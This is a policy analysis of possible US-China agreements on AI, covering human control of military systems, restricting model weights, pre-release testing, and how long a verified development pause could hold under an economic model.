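Governments could also lie about incidents. Sisson divides incidents into accidents and deliberate attacks, and a government is unlikely to use a hotline to announce its own attack. But an intelligence agency whose hackers were about to be caught might falsely report a runaway agent. The receiving government would have to check the notice against its own records, and if it caught the sender lying once, it would no longer believe that sender's warnings. This gives governments a strong reason to be honest in small cases, but only a weak one in a crisis.

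### Keeping people in control of weapons

Neither the United States nor China has explained how the rule on military decisions that Bessent described in November would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Each government would keep a rule that humans must decide on nuclear launches, even though nobody could inspect compliance. A machine that starts a nuclear war by mistake destroys its owner's country too, and the gain from automation is normally tiny. The exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to get launch orders out even if the country's leaders were dead. A crew still had to act, but the same fear could push a government to remove the crew.

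A country could gain a lot by breaking a rule against weapons that choose their own targets, because the side that reacts faster may win the battle. Violations would be nearly impossible to detect, since a drone that chose its own target looks the same afterwards as one that followed an order. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that inspection would be so unwelcome because an enemy could use a list of a country's digital weapons to prepare defences against them, whereas shells are no less effective once counted. They suggest that great powers could instead disclose their military doctrines.

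Washington and Beijing could also share methods for keeping weapons under control. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to the obvious benefit to both sides and to designs simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive. Rules for how a commander must authorise an AI-planned strike might meet the same conditions. But they could not ensure that the commander considers each strike carefully, because an officer could approve three hundred targets in an hour and still comply with the wording Bessent described.

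Kitsch Liao, who supports the idea of clear limits, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that governments should work these out first.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups

Bessent's "protocol" of May would have set this rule, which resembles NPT+, the first of four arrangements described by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Under NPT+, leading states keep the technology to themselves, agree on norms for using it, and give everyone else some of the economic benefits. They think it is the most feasible option because it requires the least from powerful states. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have to admit inspectors or give up a lead, and a terrorist with a bioweapon threatens both.

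They also list ways such a club can weaken, and several already apply to AI. Excluded countries object to the cost, companies inside the club want to sell to them, and governments overlook violations by their friends. Publishing weights helps Chinese developers win users abroad. A rule against publishing the most capable models would remove that advantage, while American companies could still sell theirs by subscription. Beijing would presumably want something in return, such as easier access to chips.

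Published weights are easy to detect because the developer announces them and anyone can download and test the model, so k in the game is close to zero. But punishment would come too late to help, since nobody can recall the files. In the game, a breach does its damage gradually, which fits a slow build-up of computing power but not a model on the internet. A useful rule would have to apply before publication.

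Theft of model weights is harder to detect, and no government wants to describe its defences to a rival. Bucknall and colleagues propose a narrower form of cooperation, a technical standard for protecting weights that each country would apply in its own way. Countries already use shared international standards for cryptographic equipment in this way. American and Chinese companies could adopt a standard for weights through the standards committees that both countries still attend.

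This approach works only if the danger eventually levels off. Once the superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, another warhead added little, so they had less reason to race. If each improvement in AI keeps bringing a worthwhile advantage, two powers could keep everyone else out and still cause the disaster themselves by racing each other.

### Testing before release

Bessent expects the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik. GCSP calls this the strongest point of agreement among governments. The American testing scheme is voluntary, though in June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, which would regulate the most powerful systems. Delo reports that China's internet regulator and planning commission have sent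 representatives into AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

Each government wants such tests for its own protection, whatever the other does. A country that releases a model capable of attacking power grids exposes its own grid first. Skipping the tests would save a company a few weeks, or up to 30 days under Trump's June order. Testing is probably close to the point where caution is worthwhile even if the other country doesn't test, so both governments could do it without trusting each other much.

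Testing together for dangerous abilities could give a rival useful knowledge. The experts who run these tests learn how to draw out a model's best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. Tests of hacking skill may also reveal which systems a country considers vulnerable. Bucknall and colleagues therefore favour shared protocols, which would cover what to test for, what result is unacceptable and what a developer should do next. They think joint work on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content, would also be fairly safe.

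The two governments could not check on each other equally well. American officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and repeat the tests themselves. Chinese officials cannot do that with a closed American model that its maker does not offer in China. Auditing methods that let an outsider confirm a test result without seeing the model would help close this gap, but they are still experimental.

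Washington also has little capacity to test its own companies' models, so it has few best practices to exchange. Citing Stanford's AI Index, Delo says that American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. Yet the main American testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

### Slowing development

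On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, went further and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports.

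The evaluators are the only part of the plan that two companies have promised, and they don't slow anyone down. Industry coordination might, but it would leave Chinese companies free to continue, so the plan depends on the third step and therefore on Beijing. The closest thing to an official Chinese response came twelve days later at the White House, where Xi asked for human control of AI but neither government accepted a limit on how fast it is developed. Chinese officials are discussing limits on the release of the most advanced models with the country's laboratories, but these would also let companies continue building them.

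Beijing has reason to avoid discussing a pause. Chinese models trail American ones by some months, and a pause would preserve that gap. Li Yan's point that neither country will stop first applies most strongly to China, which would be giving up its chance to catch up at the request of a government that restricts its access to chips.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a pause could last if both countries agreed to one. In this economic model, the follower starts six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Its progress slows as it catches up because it has less left to learn, so it needs 12 months to draw level with a leader that has stopped. The leader has those 12 months to discover a secret restart and respond.

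But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that cheats in the second year has more computing power than one that cheats in the first and can make the same progress faster. In Gan's example, the window shrinks from 12 months to 5.74 by 24 months into the pause. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the two countries need to deter cheating. Once the window falls to 6.89 months, after 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them.

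| Gan's assumptions | How long the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

Gan compares these results with Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited facilities. The pause would last 60 months, almost twice as long as the best case in the table.

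The exact months deserve little weight, since Gan assumed the national payoffs and took several other figures from the AI Futures Project's own scenario, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A government that thinks the risk is far smaller would gain less from a pause and fund less monitoring. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the danger of letting a rival's inspectors see sensitive sites, which other scholars give as the main reason arms control is rare. The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers, because a research pause becomes easier to break every month if chips keep piling up. A pause would therefore probably have to limit chips as well.

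The two analyses differ on when rivals should try to agree on limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues think verifiable limits are easiest to agree before one country pulls far ahead, because a clear leader would demand more than anyone could offer. They add that a cap might make matters worse by holding several competitors on the brink of a breakthrough. In Gan's model, rivals of similar strength also find a pause harder to keep. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Both governments may therefore be most willing to sign when either could cheat most easily.

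Current chip policy also makes verification harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues base much of their hope for verification on the chip supply chain, because a few companies make the essential parts and inspectors could follow each advanced processor from the factory to the data centre. That works while both countries buy from the same factories. But Washington won't allow the sale of better chips to China, so Huawei makes its own, and foreign suppliers have no record of them.
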